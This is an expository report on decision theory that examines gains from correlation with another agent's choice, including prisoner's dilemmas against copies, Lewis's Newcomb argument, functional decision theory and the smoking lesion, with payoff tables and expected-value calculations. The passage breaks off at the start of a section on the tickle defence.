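# Free Lunches in Decision Theory: Gains from Correlation with Another Agent's Choice

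## What a free lunch means in decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Some of its hardest cases involve two agents who reason alike but never interact. Each agent's choice is evidence about the other's, and an agent can seem to benefit from this correlation. It cooperates, finds that its counterpart did too, and ends up better off, even though its choice had no effect on the counterpart. These gains are informally called free lunches, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should pursue them.

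Suppose Ann and Ben play a game once, in separate rooms, with no way to communicate. Each can pay $1 to give the other $3, and an experimenter covers the difference. Each cares only about their own money.

| | Ben gives | Ben keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gives | Ann +$2, Ben +$2 | Ann −$1, Ben +$3 |
| Ann keeps | Ann +$3, Ben −$1 | Ann $0, Ben $0 |

Now suppose Ann knows that Ben thinks much as she does. If she gives, he has probably given as well, and she comes out about $2 ahead. If she keeps her dollar, he has probably kept his, and she gets nothing. The $2 would be a gain from correlation. It looks free because Ann has not bargained with Ben or threatened him, and giving her dollar does not affect whether his $3 arrives.

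In this report, a "free lunch" is a gain that an agent gets through a correlation with another agent's choice, without causing that choice and apparently without giving anything up. The term has no settled technical meaning. Economists mostly use it to deny that free lunches exist. In *No free lunches but plenty of cheap ones*, the economist Lawrence Summers (2016) explains the old saying as "You cannot get something for nothing." Arbitrage in finance differs from a free lunch in this report's sense because the trader causes the profit by buying at a low price in one market and selling at a higher price in another. The "no free lunch" theorems of computer science are also different. They show that no search or learning algorithm outperforms any other on average across all possible problems, and they involve no second agent.

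Both sides of the philosophical dispute can claim the word "free". Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, imagine an opponent of their view who refuses to throw away "a free $1,000" merely because taking it would be bad news about a prediction already made. Such a person would tell Ann that the free lunch is the dollar in her pocket, because she can't change what Ben has chosen or is choosing, and she may as well be a dollar richer.

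### Dominance and the prisoner's dilemma

The grid above is a payoff table, with a row for each of Ann's acts and a column for each possible state of the world, which here means each thing Ben might do. One act dominates another if it does better in every state the agent cannot affect. Keeping dominates giving for Ann because she gets $3 instead of $2 if Ben gives, and $0 instead of −$1 if he keeps. Keeping also dominates giving for Ben, who faces the same payoffs.

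If both players follow dominance, both keep the dollar. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. If both gave instead, each would be $2 richer, so the change would be a Pareto improvement, which makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Game theorists call a game a prisoner's dilemma when defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The name comes from a story about two partners in crime whom the police question separately, where defecting means confessing; here it means keeping the dollar.

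Dominance can mislead, as Wolfgang Schwarz shows in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. He describes a student who draws up a table with the columns "will pass" and "won't pass" and finds that not studying comes out ahead in both, because it is more fun. Her mistake is to treat the columns as independent of what she does. Schwarz supposes she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. With plausible values for fun and failure, studying then scores 0.1 and not studying scores −0.6.

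So the states have to be independent of the acts, but this independence can be causal or probabilistic. Two choices are causally independent when neither affects the other, as is the case with Ann's and Ben's. They are probabilistically independent when learning one doesn't change the probability of the other, which isn't true of Ann's and Ben's choices if the two are alike. Whether Ann may use dominance depends on which kind of independence rational choice requires.

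### Two expected values for one dollar

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose effects are best in expectation, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells it to choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on its performing that act. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, boil the two down to choosing the act with the best causal effect and choosing the act with the best news value. Both theories take an average of the payoffs, weighted by probability. They disagree about the weights:

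Causal expected value of act *a* = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

Evidential expected value of act *a* = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*a*, *s*)

The sum runs over the states *s*, and U(*a*, *s*) is the payoff of act *a* in state *s*. P(*s*) is the agent's unconditional probability for *s*, and P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of *s* given that the agent performs *a*. This simple form of the causal formula works only for states the act can't affect.

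In the causal calculation, let *p* be Ann's probability that Ben gives. Giving is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 dollars, and keeping is worth 3*p* dollars. Keeping is worth $1 more whatever *p* is, so Ann doesn't need to estimate *p*.

The evidential calculation does need an estimate of how likely Ben's choice is to match Ann's. If Ann is 80% confident that they match, giving is worth 0.8 × $2 − 0.2 × $1 = $1.40 and keeping is worth 0.2 × $3 = $0.60, so by this calculation she should give. Schwarz gives an example with the same 80% and the traditional prison terms. Each prisoner gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets eight years. The evidential expectation is then 2.4 years in prison for staying silent and 4 years for confessing.

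The correlation strength, Δ, is the probability Ann assigns to Ben cooperating if she cooperates, minus the probability she assigns to it if she defects. By the evidential formula, giving the dollar has a higher expected value than keeping it when 3Δ > 1, so when Δ is above one third. At 80% matching, Δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, well above that threshold. If Ann's choice is no evidence about Ben's, Δ is zero and an evidential decision theorist keeps the dollar too.

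A causal decision theorist will accept the arithmetic but deny that it gives Ann a reason to give, because the $1.40 reflects what she would learn about Ben by giving, and learning it would not change his choice. In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis charged that EDT amounts to an irrational policy of managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think Lewis was right about EDT but chose the wrong case to prove it, because some of EDT's rivals give the same verdict in that case. So one can be sceptical of EDT and still think that some gains from correlation are worth pursuing.

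### Functional decision theory and updateless choice

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, is one of those rivals. An agent who follows it chooses as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Ann would ask what happens if her reasoning ends in "give". If Ben reasons the same way, he gives too and she gets $2, whereas she gets nothing if their reasoning ends in "keep". In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares even hold that an agent who controls its own algorithm thereby controls the one its twin runs. That claim is hard to accept. The theory also needs a model of what depends on a procedure's output, and MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would build that model from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call this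 perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Will MacAskill remarks in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that many in the rationality community (the online circle in which the theory grew up) take it very seriously, but academic decision theorists do not.

Updateless choice is a separate idea. It means following the policy that looked best before one's present information came in. Suppose the game is changed so that Ben moves first and Ann sees what he did. Ben predicts Ann's response correctly nine times in ten, and he gives only if he predicts that she would give in return. In advance, a policy of giving in return is worth 0.9 × $2 = $1.80 to Ann, and a policy of always keeping is worth 0.1 × $3 = $0.30. Once she has the $3, though, giving in return would leave her with only $2, so causal and evidential decision theorists both keep the money. An updateless Ann still gives,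 because that policy was worth more in advance.

FDT as MacDermott and colleagues define it includes updateless choice, but being updateless makes no difference in the original game, because Ann sees nothing before she chooses. An updateless version of CDT still defects there, even against an exact copy.

### Where the correlation comes from

Ann's evidence about Ben may rest on a common cause, such as training by the same teachers, or on shared reasoning, where both work through the same considerations. In the limiting case, Ben is a perfect copy of Ann. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), theories including EDT, FDT and even some variants of CDT imply that two agents with identical source code should cooperate. *A Case for Cooperation* works out when causes that influence both players make cooperation the best policy in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

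A shared history is a somewhat different link from a shared computation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare two working calculators on opposite sides of the world, which must agree on 6288 + 1048, with two calculators that both happen to be pink. If the owner of one pink calculator had bought a green one instead, the other would still be pink. An FDT agent counts only shared computation, whereas an evidential decision theorist counts any correlation that remains given what the agent already knows. For example, if Ann and Ben are alike only in that their upbringing makes both feel generous, and Ann has already noticed that she feels generous, she may learn little more about Ben from actually giving.

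The correlation may instead come from a prediction. Ben need not resemble Ann if he can foresee what she will do and acts on it, as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem. Prediction can also run in both directions. The LessWrong entry *Acausal trade* describes two agents who each work out what the other wants and do it, perhaps without any direct evidence that the other exists. In all these cases, the other agent's act must be sensitive to one's own. Soares illustrates this in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it. An FDT agent defects if the rock is its only opponent. Likewise, if Ben gives to everybody, Δ is zero and Ann loses nothing by keeping her dollar.

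Or Ben might be able to inspect a commitment Ann has made. Each might hand over a written rule before play and read the other's. When the rules are computer programs, game theorists call an equilibrium of this game a program equilibrium. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) considers programs called FairBots, which cooperate when they can prove that the opponent will. One FairBot's output has no causal effect on the other's. Even so, no opponent can get the tempting payoff from defecting while a FairBot cooperates.

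This case is the easiest to explain, because Ben responds to a rule that Ann caused him to read. Only her later act has no effect on him. A causal decision theorist therefore has an ordinary reason to sign a binding rule if she can do so early enough, but she will want to be free of it when she has to pay.

### What a free lunch can cost

Giving costs Ann a dollar, and at 80% matching there is a one-in-five chance, if she gives, that Ben has kept his. She is then $1 down and he is $3 up. The correlation makes giving a good bet under evidential decision theory, but Ann still gives up the dollar. The agents Soares has in mind cooperate if and only if that gets them more of what they want, so warmth towards similar agents plays no part.

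Making the correlation hold can also take effort and money. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) imagines a mystical brand X that compels its bearer to cooperate with any other bearer of X. Two bearers do well together, but neither need cooperate with the bearer of an otherwise identical brand Y, so somebody has to ensure that everyone wears the same brand. Precommitment is the closest real equivalent, and Yudkowsky and Soares criticize it for requiring foresight and sometimes resources. If Ann and Ben would otherwise both keep, a binding contract to give is worth $2 to each of them, but a notary who charges each $2.50 leaves them both $0.50 worse off than they would be without the contract. Choosing updatelessly doesn't solve this problem. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Who's afraid of acausal trades* observes that it exploits coordination that already exists but doesn't help establish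 it between agents who had not thought about each other.

A policy can also lose in other situations where it applies. Every time a gift arrives, the updateless Ann who answers gifts ends up a dollar worse off than if she had pocketed it. MacAskill devised a far harsher case, which *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* retells in altered form. An agent must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box will cover the room in glitter that takes hours to clean up. The left-hand box holds a deadly bomb if a long-dead predictor foresaw that the agent, on seeing a bomb there, would go right; otherwise it is empty. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. A policy of going left almost always avoids the cleaning, at a risk of death so small that it may well seem worth taking beforehand. But the agent in the story can see the bomb, and the policy still requires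 going left. MacAskill takes this to refute FDT. The post replies that one's earlier self would have wanted to commit to going left, and concedes that whether a real person could keep such a commitment is an empirical question.

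## The prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself

Ann expected Ben to match her because he thinks much as she does. Philosophers often strengthen this correlation by making Ben a copy of Ann. Neither choice affects the other, but anyone who knows one of them knows both. Cooperating therefore seems to guarantee mutual cooperation, even though defecting is still the dominant act.

### Lewis's thousand and million

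In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) replaced the prison sentences with money. Ann and Ben sit apart, and each can take or leave $1,000 in a transparent box. If either leaves the thousand, the other receives an opaque box containing $1,000,000. Taking the thousand is defecting, which Lewis calls "ratting".

| | Ben leaves his thousand | Ben takes his thousand |
|---|---|---|
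| Ann leaves hers | Ann $1,000,000, Ben $1,000,000 | Ann $0, Ben $1,001,000 |
| Ann takes hers | Ann $1,001,000, Ben $0 | Ann $1,000, Ben $1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because each player gains $1,000 by taking the thousand, whatever the other does, yet each ends up with a million if neither takes it and only a thousand if both do. Lewis picked the sums to match Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. In that problem Ann faces the boxes alone, and her opaque box contains the million if and only if a predictor foresaw that she would leave the thousand. Lewis argued that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side.

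In both the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem, Ann can take a thousand, and nothing she does now affects whether she gets a million. The apparent difference is that her million depends on Ben's choice in the first and on a prediction in the second. Lewis argues in steps that this difference is inessential. The prediction doesn't have to come before Ann's choice, as long as her choice can't affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, provided the million depends on some process whose outcome could have been used to predict her choice. One such process would be to build a replica of Ann, put it in a replica of her situation and watch what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of bits in a computer, and even a poor one would have some predictive value. Lewis points out that the most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament,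 such as Ben.

### How much correlation is enough

Lewis also worked out how poor the replica can be before evidential and causal decision theory stop disagreeing. He averages two of Ann's conditional probabilities. Let *A* be her probability that Ben takes his thousand given that she takes hers, and *B* her probability that he leaves his given that she leaves hers. Let *M* be the value of the million, and *r* the value of the thousand as a fraction of it. Then:

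Evidential value of leaving = *B* × *M*

Evidential value of taking = *rM* + (1 − *A*) × *M*

Leaving has the higher value when *B* > *r* + 1 − *A*, which is the same as *A* + *B* > 1 + *r*. Dividing both sides by two gives Lewis's threshold for what he calls average estimated reliability:

(*A* + *B*)/2 > (1 + *r*)/2

If value is proportional to money, *r* is 0.001 and the threshold is .5005, so Ben has to match Ann only slightly more often than a coin would. In *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, Badici (2023) gives an example with $1,100 in place of the million, which raises the threshold to .9545.

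Lewis's condition is simpler when written in terms of the correlation strength Δ. Ann's probability that Ben leaves his thousand is *B* if she leaves hers and 1 − *A* if she takes it, so Δ = *A* + *B* − 1, and the condition becomes Δ > *r*. In a footnote to *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, the philosopher John Leslie (1991) does the same conversion for a dilemma in which defecting adds one minute of freedom to a possible million. He puts the required reliability at 0.5000005 and the required correlation at one in a million.

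The rule covers any dilemma in which each player can pay a cost *c* to give the other a benefit *b*:

Evidential value of cooperating = P(Ben cooperates | Ann cooperates) × *b* − *c*

Evidential value of defecting = P(Ben cooperates | Ann defects) × *b*

The first exceeds the second by Δ·*b* − *c*. An evidential decision theorist therefore cooperates if Δ·*b* > *c*. The last two columns below show this difference for the previous section's dollar game and for Lewis's game. The second column assumes that Ben is equally likely to match Ann whatever she chooses.

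| Δ | Chance that Ben matches Ann | *b* must exceed | Ann pays $1 to give $3 | Ann forgoes $1,000 to give $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | *c* | +$2.00 | +$999,000 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 1.67*c* | +$0.80 | +$599,000 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 10*c* | −$0.70 | +$99,000 |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 100*c* | −$0.97 | +$9,000 |
| 0.001 | 50.05% | 1,000*c* | −$0.997 | $0 |
| 0 | 50% | no benefit is enough | −$1.00 | −$1,000 |

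A high chance of matching does not imply a high Δ. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel, whose argument Badici discusses, imagined a prisoner who is nearly certain that both players will make a particular choice, but for unrelated reasons. Suppose Ann is 99% sure that she will cooperate and, independently, 99% sure that Ben will. They will match about 98% of the time, yet Δ is zero, because her defecting would give her no evidence about his choice. Sobel concluded that not every prisoner's dilemma with near-certain matching is a Newcomb problem. Badici accepts the example but thinks it doesn't address Lewis's argument, which was about how similarly the two players reason. Ann also needs that similarity for her choice to be evidence about Ben's.

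The rule also assumes that Ann's cost is the same whatever Ben does. In Schwarz's example, confessing saves a prisoner one year if his partner stays silent and three years if his partner confesses, so Δ alone doesn't determine which choice is better. Suppose the partner's chance of staying silent is 60% if the prisoner stays silent and 20% if the prisoner confesses. Δ is then 0.4, and the expected sentence is 3.8 years for silence and 4 for confession. If those chances are 40% and zero, Δ is still 0.4, but the expected sentence is 5.2 years for silence and 5 for confession.

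Hamilton's rule in biology is an inequality of the same form. According to LSE's *Where does altruism come from* (2015), otherwise very different models of how cooperation evolves all require relatedness multiplied by benefit to exceed cost. Relatedness takes the place of Δ, roughly because a gene for helping can spread if those it helps are likely enough to carry it too. But Hamilton's rule describes which behaviour spreads, and it doesn't require any animal to treat its own choice as evidence. Human twins don't seem to either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions experiments in which real twins cooperated more than strangers did, but finds no sign that they did so by reasoning about correlation.

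### Deterministic twins

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the strongest case for cooperating. In his thought experiment, you are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy you perfectly, move the copy too far away for any signal to travel between you before you have both chosen, and give both of you exactly the same inputs: a room, a whiteboard and some markers. Each of you can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for yourself.

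Unless a computer malfunctions, you and the copy will do the same thing. If you want a sentence to appear on the copy's whiteboard, you can write it on your own. If someone offered you ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, you would fail whatever you tried. Carlsmith therefore thinks it is a mistake to defect on the grounds that defecting is better even if the copy cooperates, because you can't defect while the copy cooperates. You can get a million dollars by cooperating or a thousand by defecting.

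He also objects to the numbers a causal decision theorist would use. If you start out 99% confident that your copy will defect, the causal formula values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. But you should expect neither amount, because you will get $1,000,000 if you cooperate and $1,000 if you defect. A causal decision theorist can reply that the figures are meant to compare the effects of the two acts, not to forecast what you will receive, and that the $1,000 difference between them is right whatever probability you start from.

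Leslie reached a similar view by imagining that he walks up to what looks like a giant mirror and touches flesh instead of glass. The universe is symmetrical and deterministic, and the figure opposite is his double. If he throws a stone and kills a bird, his double kills one too. He doesn't cause the second death, but he can make certain of it by throwing his own stone. Leslie calls this "quasi-causation" and holds that it is as good as causation for getting things done. The double equally quasi-causes Leslie's throw.

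Leslie then imagines a prisoner's dilemma against a computer replica that copies his behavior almost perfectly. He gets a thousand minutes of freedom if both confess and a million if both keep quiet. He tests the replica by biting his tongue and waving his arms, then decides not to confess. To show what is wrong with the dominance argument for confessing, he replaces the replica with an actor who tries to imitate him but occasionally slips. The payoff table is the same, but he argues that it would be foolish to confess on that basis.

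Lewis could agree about the actor. Leslie's movements affect what the actor does, so dominance doesn't apply, just as it didn't for the student who would rather not study. Leslie also needs to claim that guaranteeing an outcome matters to a chooser as much as causing it. His bird example makes this claim attractive, but someone who thinks only effects count won't feel forced to accept it.

#### What "control" means here

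Carlsmith says that for practical purposes you control what your copy does, and he accepts an odd consequence. Suppose you were copied on Monday and you both choose on Friday. Monday's program already had a definite output for Friday's inputs, so your choice on Friday settles what was true of that program on Monday. You don't change Monday from one state to another, but Carlsmith argues that in a deterministic world nobody changes the future in that sense either, and we still deliberate about it. He relies on compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even if earlier events determined it.

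A commenter objected that Carlsmith's reason for throwing out the mismatched outcomes also rules out one of the matching ones, since only one is consistent with the program the authorities copied. If that program is going to defect, mutual cooperation is as impossible as a mismatch. That is true, but before choosing, you can already rule out the mismatches and don't yet know which matching outcome is possible. Most deliberation in a deterministic world has to treat outcomes as possible when the person choosing can't yet rule them out.

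Nate Soares dislikes Carlsmith's talk of controlling someone else. If two rooms contain exactly the same mind with the same experiences, he thinks, no further fact makes one of them you, so you act in both rooms rather than controlling someone else from one of them. Real people are seldom that alike, but to cooperate they only need to share the part of their reasoning that settles the choice. Soares gives the example of two people across a room who both recognise a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best if the other player cooperates too. They reach the same answer because they do the same short calculation, and neither controls the other. If they instead had to draw matching pictures that would amuse a child, they would probably fail, because a drawing depends on too much that they don't share.

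This is more careful than the claim in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that an agent controls its twin's algorithm. Carlsmith finds it coherent but isn't fully convinced. If his decision procedure were running in a squid-like creature ten light years away, he would still feel that he controlled something very distant. He suspects the remaining disagreement is about how best to talk.

I'd be wrong to rest the case for cooperation on the idea that both copies are you, though.

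Each twin in Carlsmith's story wants money only for itself, so it gains nothing from a million paid to the other. Carlsmith would also cooperate with a copy he could tell apart from himself, for example because it wore a red hat and he wore a blue one. He would cooperate even if the authorities in the story had altered the copy's values, provided that the two choices stayed strongly correlated and mutual cooperation paid enough.

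Soares thinks imperfect copies need no new principle. He suggests splitting an imperfect prediction into a case where the predictor reasoned correctly and a case where it in effect guessed. Ben can be treated the same way. Ann would see an 80% match if there were a 60% chance that he is an exact copy and a 40% chance that he tosses a coin. Cooperating gains her *b* − *c* if he is a copy and loses her *c* if he isn't, so her expected gain is Δ(*b* − *c*) − (1 − Δ)*c* = Δ·*b* − *c*, as before. Carlsmith doubts that "usually right" can always be replaced with "sometimes infallible", and Soares agrees that this works only in simple problems where the reason for the match makes no difference.

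### Why Lewis would still take the thousand

Lewis argued that the puzzles are the same, and he gave the same answer to both. Each partner should take the thousand, "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", and however certain they are of deciding alike. Suppose that Ann and Ben have both left their money and have a million each. Lewis would say that Ann could have had $1,001,000, because Ben would have left his thousand whatever she did. If they had both taken the money, she would have had nothing by leaving hers. Either way, taking the thousand makes her $1,000 better off than she would have been if she had left it.

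*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) lists Allan Gibbard, William Harper and James Joyce alongside Lewis as defenders of defecting against a perfect copy. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a causal reasoner who defects on the same grounds in a version of the case with Lewis's payoffs.

With deterministic twins, much depends on the phrase "would otherwise have been". Ann has to imagine her own act changing while Ben's stays the same, which their shared program rules out. Carlsmith thinks she should ignore a possibility like that when deciding what to do. But a causal decision theorist can reply that we imagine such things all the time. When someone says that a glass would have broken if she had dropped it, she pictures a small change in her hand and leaves the rest of the world as it was, even if determinism is true and that change would have required a different past. I don't think either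 side can show that the other's way of imagining is incoherent.

 

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* argues that someone programming an agent that will face a perfect copy of itself should not have it follow causal decision theory. Lewis could accept that advice, since the programmer's choice causes what both copies do. It is harder to settle what a copy should do once it is running. The paper recommends cooperating there too, even with an opponent whose choice matches only 90% of the time. Defenders of cooperation often add that cooperating twins end up richer, an argument better known from Newcomb's problem.

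*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) makes a more limited case for defecting. It uses Lewis's payoffs but assumes that neither player knows much about how the other decides. This assumption reasonably describes many real dilemmas, but not the twins'. Even under it, an evidential decision theorist would leave the thousand if she put Δ above 0.001, so she would have to know very little about how the other player decides before evidential and causal decision theory agreed.

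#### Binmore and the fallacy of the twins

A more general argument for cooperating starts from the premise that two rational people facing the same problem must choose alike. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and since both players prefer the first, both should cooperate. In *Game Theory*, the game theorist Ken Binmore (2007) calls this the fallacy of the twins. He objects that a player who reasons this way treats her opponent as if he would copy whichever choice she made. A rational opponent will make the rational choice, and only one of the two choices is rational, so she can't rule out the outcomes in which they choose differently by assuming that he would repeat her mistake.

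This is a strong objection to an argument from shared rationality. The premise that two rational players will choose alike doesn't settle what they will choose, since it also holds if defecting is rational and they both defect. Carlsmith's twins, however, match because they run the same program on the same inputs, and they would match even if the program were foolish. Lewis himself noted that partners may be alike because they are prone to the same sorts of irrationality. Programs that recognise their own code would also match even if they were foolish, but this is much less clear for the friends who Douglas Hofstadter hoped would reason alike in a one-shot dilemma.

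Binmore's second objection does apply to the software twins. He holds that the players in a prisoner's dilemma choose independently, so if their choices are correlated at all, they are playing a different game. The symmetry argument is then "a correct analysis of the wrong game". He allows that the argument would be right about genetically identical twins if the question were which inherited behaviour best promotes fitness, but that game has only one player.

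The software twins choose independently in the sense that neither choice affects the other, but not in the sense that neither choice is evidence about the other. Binmore is entitled to reserve the name "prisoner's dilemma" for games without such evidence, but Ann still has to decide whether to take the thousand dollars in front of her, and renaming her game doesn't help her decide.

#### Bermúdez's two missing outcomes

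José Luis Bermúdez rejects Lewis's claim that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. As Badici reconstructs his 2013 argument, a prisoner's dilemma can be a Newcomb problem only if each player is confident that the other is similar enough to simulate her. Such a player can't take seriously the two outcomes in which the players choose differently. That leaves her with only two outcomes to consider, so she no longer believes that she is in a prisoner's dilemma.

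Badici replies that Lewis never required such confidence, and the .5005 threshold supports him. At 55% matching, Ann expects a mismatch nearly half the time, so all four outcomes are possible, but she should still leave the thousand according to evidential decision theory. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also defends Lewis against Bermúdez. The objection does have some force when the other player is a perfect copy and only two outcomes remain, although cooperating seems most sensible in that case.

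Bermúdez later added that a prisoner's dilemma is a strategic choice, in which each player must consider that the other is also choosing, whereas Newcomb's predictor has no preferences about the outcome and doesn't really choose. Badici replies that the predictor could have done otherwise and can prefer true predictions to false ones. That makes it a kind of player, though a very different one from Ben, who wants money. The puzzles may still be different kinds of problem, but Ann's two expected values are the same in both, and so is the dispute over which of them should guide her.

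### What the cooperating twin pays

When Ann leaves her thousand, she gives it up for certain, and Ben receives his million because she does. She receives her own million because Ben leaves his thousand. Each twin therefore pays *c* and receives *b*, for a gain of *b* − *c*. The arrangement looks free because no contract links the two payments.

Correlation alone doesn't produce a gain. If Ann and Ben could only hand each other a dollar, *b* would equal *c*, and Ann would end up where she started even if Ben were a perfect copy of her. Lewis's twins gain $999,000 each because someone has put money in the opaque boxes. Outside thought experiments, the gain has to come from help that is worth more to the recipient than it costs the giver.

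With an imperfect copy, Ann may give up the thousand and get nothing. At 50.1% matching, Δ is 0.002, and leaving the thousand is still $1,000 better than taking it by the evidential formula. But if she leaves it, there is a 49.9% chance that she gets nothing while Ben gets $1,001,000. Ben's result is the only one in the table where a player gets the million without giving up the thousand, and it becomes less likely for either player as the two become more alike.

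## Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

Lewis's partners make matching choices because they reason alike. But an act can also be evidence of a good outcome when no one else is reasoning, for example because one gene causes both a habit and a disease. In Newcomb's problem, people who act on the evidence tend to end up rich. In the smoking lesion, a puzzle with almost the same structure, they give up a pleasure for evidence that they will stay healthy, but giving it up doesn't lower their risk of disease. Anyone who thinks Ann should act on the evidence in Newcomb's problem but not in the smoking lesion has to explain how the cases differ.

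### Newcomb's problem at 99% accuracy

In Newcomb's problem, Ann's opaque box contains the million if and only if a predictor foresaw that she would leave the thousand in the transparent one. Philosophers call leaving it one-boxing and taking both boxes two-boxing. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, as Yudkowsky and Soares assume, the evidential expected values are:

One-boxing = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

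Two-boxing = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

A causal decision theorist uses the same probability of getting the million to evaluate both acts, because the box is already full or empty, so she two-boxes for the extra $1,000. She can also work out that the predictor probably predicted this and left the box empty.

About 990 of every thousand one-boxers become millionaires, compared with about ten of every thousand two-boxers. So one-boxers ask two-boxers why, if they're so smart, they aren't rich. Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had any choice about the million, since by the time they chose, "there were no millions to be had". He agreed with Gibbard and Harper that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*,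 Arif Ahmed's 2014 defense of EDT, causalists generally concede that it would be rational to turn oneself into a one-boxer before the prediction.

Lewis then argued that one-boxers needn't also accept that moral. Suppose the predictor promises a million for whichever choice is irrational by evidential standards. Once Ann believes him, making that choice would be wonderful news, which makes it rational by those same standards, so the promise contradicts itself. A causal decision theorist can know in advance that following her theory will lose her the million, whereas an evidential decision theorist can lose out in this way only if she doesn't expect to. Lewis called the result a standoff.

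Yudkowsky and Soares deny that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. They grant that a different predictor could, for example by paying only people who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet. But Newcomb's predictor gives Ann the million as long as she predictably takes one box, however she reaches that decision. This is a fair answer to the charge that the problem unfairly favors one-boxers, though a causalist will point out that Ann can no longer affect what the predictor expected of her.

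#### Who counts as facing the same choice

The taunt rests on a comparison between one-boxers and two-boxers. In *Why ain'cha rich? (EDC, ch.7, part 1)*, a post on Ahmed's book, Schwarz objects to how one-boxers make this comparison. He points out that first-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but nobody gets rich by buying a first-class ticket. He would compare Ann only with people who had the same amount in their opaque box, among whom two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more. Ahmed would compare her with people who had the same information when they chose, and in that group one-boxers do far better. Schwarz admits that neither can justify his comparison without assuming the theory it supports.

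He also gives a case, from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, in which evidential decision theorists end up poorer than causal decision theorists. The Yankees beat the Red Sox nine times in ten. A bet on the Yankees pays $1 if they win and costs $2 if they lose, while a bet on the Red Sox pays $2 if they win and costs $1 if they lose. Before Ann bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet. Either way, the Red Sox bet looks better to an evidential decision theorist, because a win pays $2 instead of $1 and a loss costs $1 instead of $2. She would therefore bet on the Red Sox every time and lose an average of 70 cents a game, while a causal decision theorist would bet on the Yankees and make an average of 70 cents.

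Ahmed replies that Ann can't foresee this loss from the information she has when she bets. If the predictor has told her she will win, she should expect more from betting on the Red Sox. Ahmed is right about that, but he is measuring success with the conditional probabilities that only an evidential decision theorist thinks she should act on.

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer answer the taunt by arguing that the mark of rationality is creating wealth over the long run, not having it. By that standard, Ann gets no credit for a million that was in the box before she arrived. The paper concludes that the taunt doesn't settle the debate, which seems right. The millionaires are good evidence that it pays to be a one-boxer, but they don't show whether Ann should leave the $1,000 behind now.

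### A lesion that causes smoking and cancer

The smoking lesion problem is set in an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and, separately, gives them cancer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of people with the lesion develop a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to Ann, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. She doesn't know whether she has the lesion.

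Suppose that half of a thousand people have it, and that they smoke as follows:

| | Smokers | Abstainers |
|---|---|---|
| With the lesion | 400 | 100 |
| Without the lesion | 100 | 400 |
| Expected cancers | 397 | 103 |

If Ann treats herself as a random member of this group, her chance of cancer is 79.4% given that she smokes and 20.6% given that she abstains. The evidential value of abstaining is 0.794 × $1,000,000 = $794,000, and that of smoking is 0.206 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $207,000. EDT therefore seems to recommend abstaining. Yet if all 500 smokers had abstained, the whole group would still have had 500 expected cancers, and each smoker would have lost $1,000 worth of pleasure. The abstainers are healthier because fewer of them have the lesion.

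Almost everyone thinks Ann should smoke, and causalists use her case to argue against one-boxing. They say she can't remove a lesion by abstaining, any more than she can fill a box by leaving the thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares think the comparison is unfair to EDT. If the people in the table all followed EDT and shared Ann's beliefs, none of them would smoke, and there would be no correlation. The example therefore works only if the table describes people who decide differently from Ann and she doesn't know that.

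### The tickle defence

The usual defence of EDT starts from the idea that the lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them an urge to, and people can generally tell whether they have an urge. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this idea in the early 1980s, and it became known as the tickle defence, after the sensation that reveals the lesion.

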